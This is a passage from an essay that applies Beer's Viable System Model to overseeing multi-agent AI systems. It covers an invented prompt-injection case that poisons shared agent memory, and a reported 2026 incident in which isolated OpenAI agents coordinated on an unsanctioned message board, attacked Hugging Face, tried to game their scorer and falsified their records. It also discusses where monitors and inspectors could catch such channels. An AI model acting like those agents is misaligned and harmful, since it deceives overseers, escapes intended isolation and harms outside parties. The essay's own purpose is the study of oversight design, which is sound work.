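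In one invented example, a purchasing agent reads a document that contains hidden instructions. It obeys them and writes false entries in the memory it shares with other agents, which then act on those entries. The summaries sent to human supervisors make the whole sequence look legitimate. Guarding the purchasing agent alone is not enough because the agents share memory.

CASE limits each agent to the tools it needs, and a gateway checks the agent's permission at every call. Only agents with permission can write to shared memory, and each entry includes its source and expires after a set time. Barriers between groups of agents limit how far an error can spread. The company also runs simulations with hostile agents and false entries to test these defences.

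A label on a memory entry can't show whether the entry is true, because the purchasing agent did write the false entries and their labels would be valid. The label helps afterwards, when someone needs to find and delete everything that agent wrote. The restriction on tools is stronger protection, because it still applies whatever a document leads the agent to try.

For critical work, CASE calls for different base models or "verified independent failure modes". The evidence on shared errors favours the second option, since using models from two providers doesn't show that they fail independently. To check this, a company would have to run both models on examples with known answers and count how often they get the same one wrong.

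Telukunta and colleagues don't report testing these defences against a real attack. They also require each workflow to declare the channels it shares with others, and block deployment if they find an undeclared one. This covers channels that exist before deployment, but agents may create others while running.

### A channel missing from the diagram

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI did create such a channel. OpenAI was testing their ability to break into software and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, which they reached through an internal service that OpenAI had provided for another purpose. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts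 AI models and datasets.

Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. The agents also tried to falsify their records because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read them.

METR doesn't use Beer's model. Describing the incident in terms of his functions is an interpretation made with hindsight, and it can't show that a company using his model would have prevented the attack.

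System 3\* had the clearest opportunity to detect the board. The agents were not meant to message each other at all, so an inspector could have spotted the discrepancy at once by comparing actual traffic with the design, without understanding the messages. More than 50 agents were taking part within hours of the first message on 8 July, and the attack began on 11 July. A daily check could have found the board before the attack, but a check every two weeks probably would not have.

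System 3, which manages shared resources, might have detected the unusual use of the internal service. OpenAI has since described agents using unsanctioned message boards in training from May, which System 4 might have recognized as an earlier warning. METR did not investigate those boards, so it is unclear whether anyone knew about them before July. An algedonic alarm could have gone off automatically when supposedly isolated agents first communicated.

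Relying on an agent to report the attack would have been unwise. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined it, although agents recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. One agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out, according to a passage quoted in a LessWrong discussion, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, but staying out would not by itself have warned anyone.

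The agents on the board also developed functions like those in Beer's model. One agent issued about a tenth of all work assignments during its active periods, which resembles System 3. Others used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other's work, which resembles System 2, though they still sometimes came into conflict. Coordination and control can make a group more effective at something its designer never wanted. To distinguish such a group from a well-run company, an evaluator has to ask what purpose Beer's functions serve, as well as whether they are present.

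The investigation shows how hard inspection is at this scale. Three investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, and delegated much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in OpenAI's experiment. The agents found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, all of them small tests, and missed several cases the investigators knew about.

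The transcripts still contained useful evidence, because the agents had made little apparent effort to falsify their written reasoning. The investigators also had the messages themselves as a separate source. An inspector who had only the agents' records of their own actions would have been less likely to notice the falsifications.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although METR states that the published version omits nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. A participant in the LessWrong discussion wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as US transport accident investigators. Inspectors gain little by bypassing a unit's own reports if the organization under inspection can decide what they see or publish.

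### What the model can contribute

A defender of Beer can accept all of this and still recommend the model, because it shows where an organization needs checks, even though other methods have to make those checks reliable. In the example above, even the auditor that misses 60 per cent of errors would have found eight, whereas the team alone would have found none.

This defence is sound, but it means abandoning the claim that a system with all the functions is viable. It also relies on other fields for most of the methods. Access controls limit what a compromised agent can do, statistics is used to decide how many outputs to sample, and planted faults are used to measure what an auditor misses. Security specialists also look for every route by which one component can reach another, including unintended ones. Beer's charts show the channels an organization should have, so anyone who inspects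 only those channels would miss a message board like the one at OpenAI.

Even the model's placement of checks is incomplete, because within a single level System 3\* inspects operations on behalf of System 3, and nobody inspects System 3 itself. Recursion can fill this gap, since an inspector from the larger system that contains the company can examine its managers too. The dental company's founder could hire an outside security tester once a year to plant a false audit finding and see whether the optimizer suppresses it.
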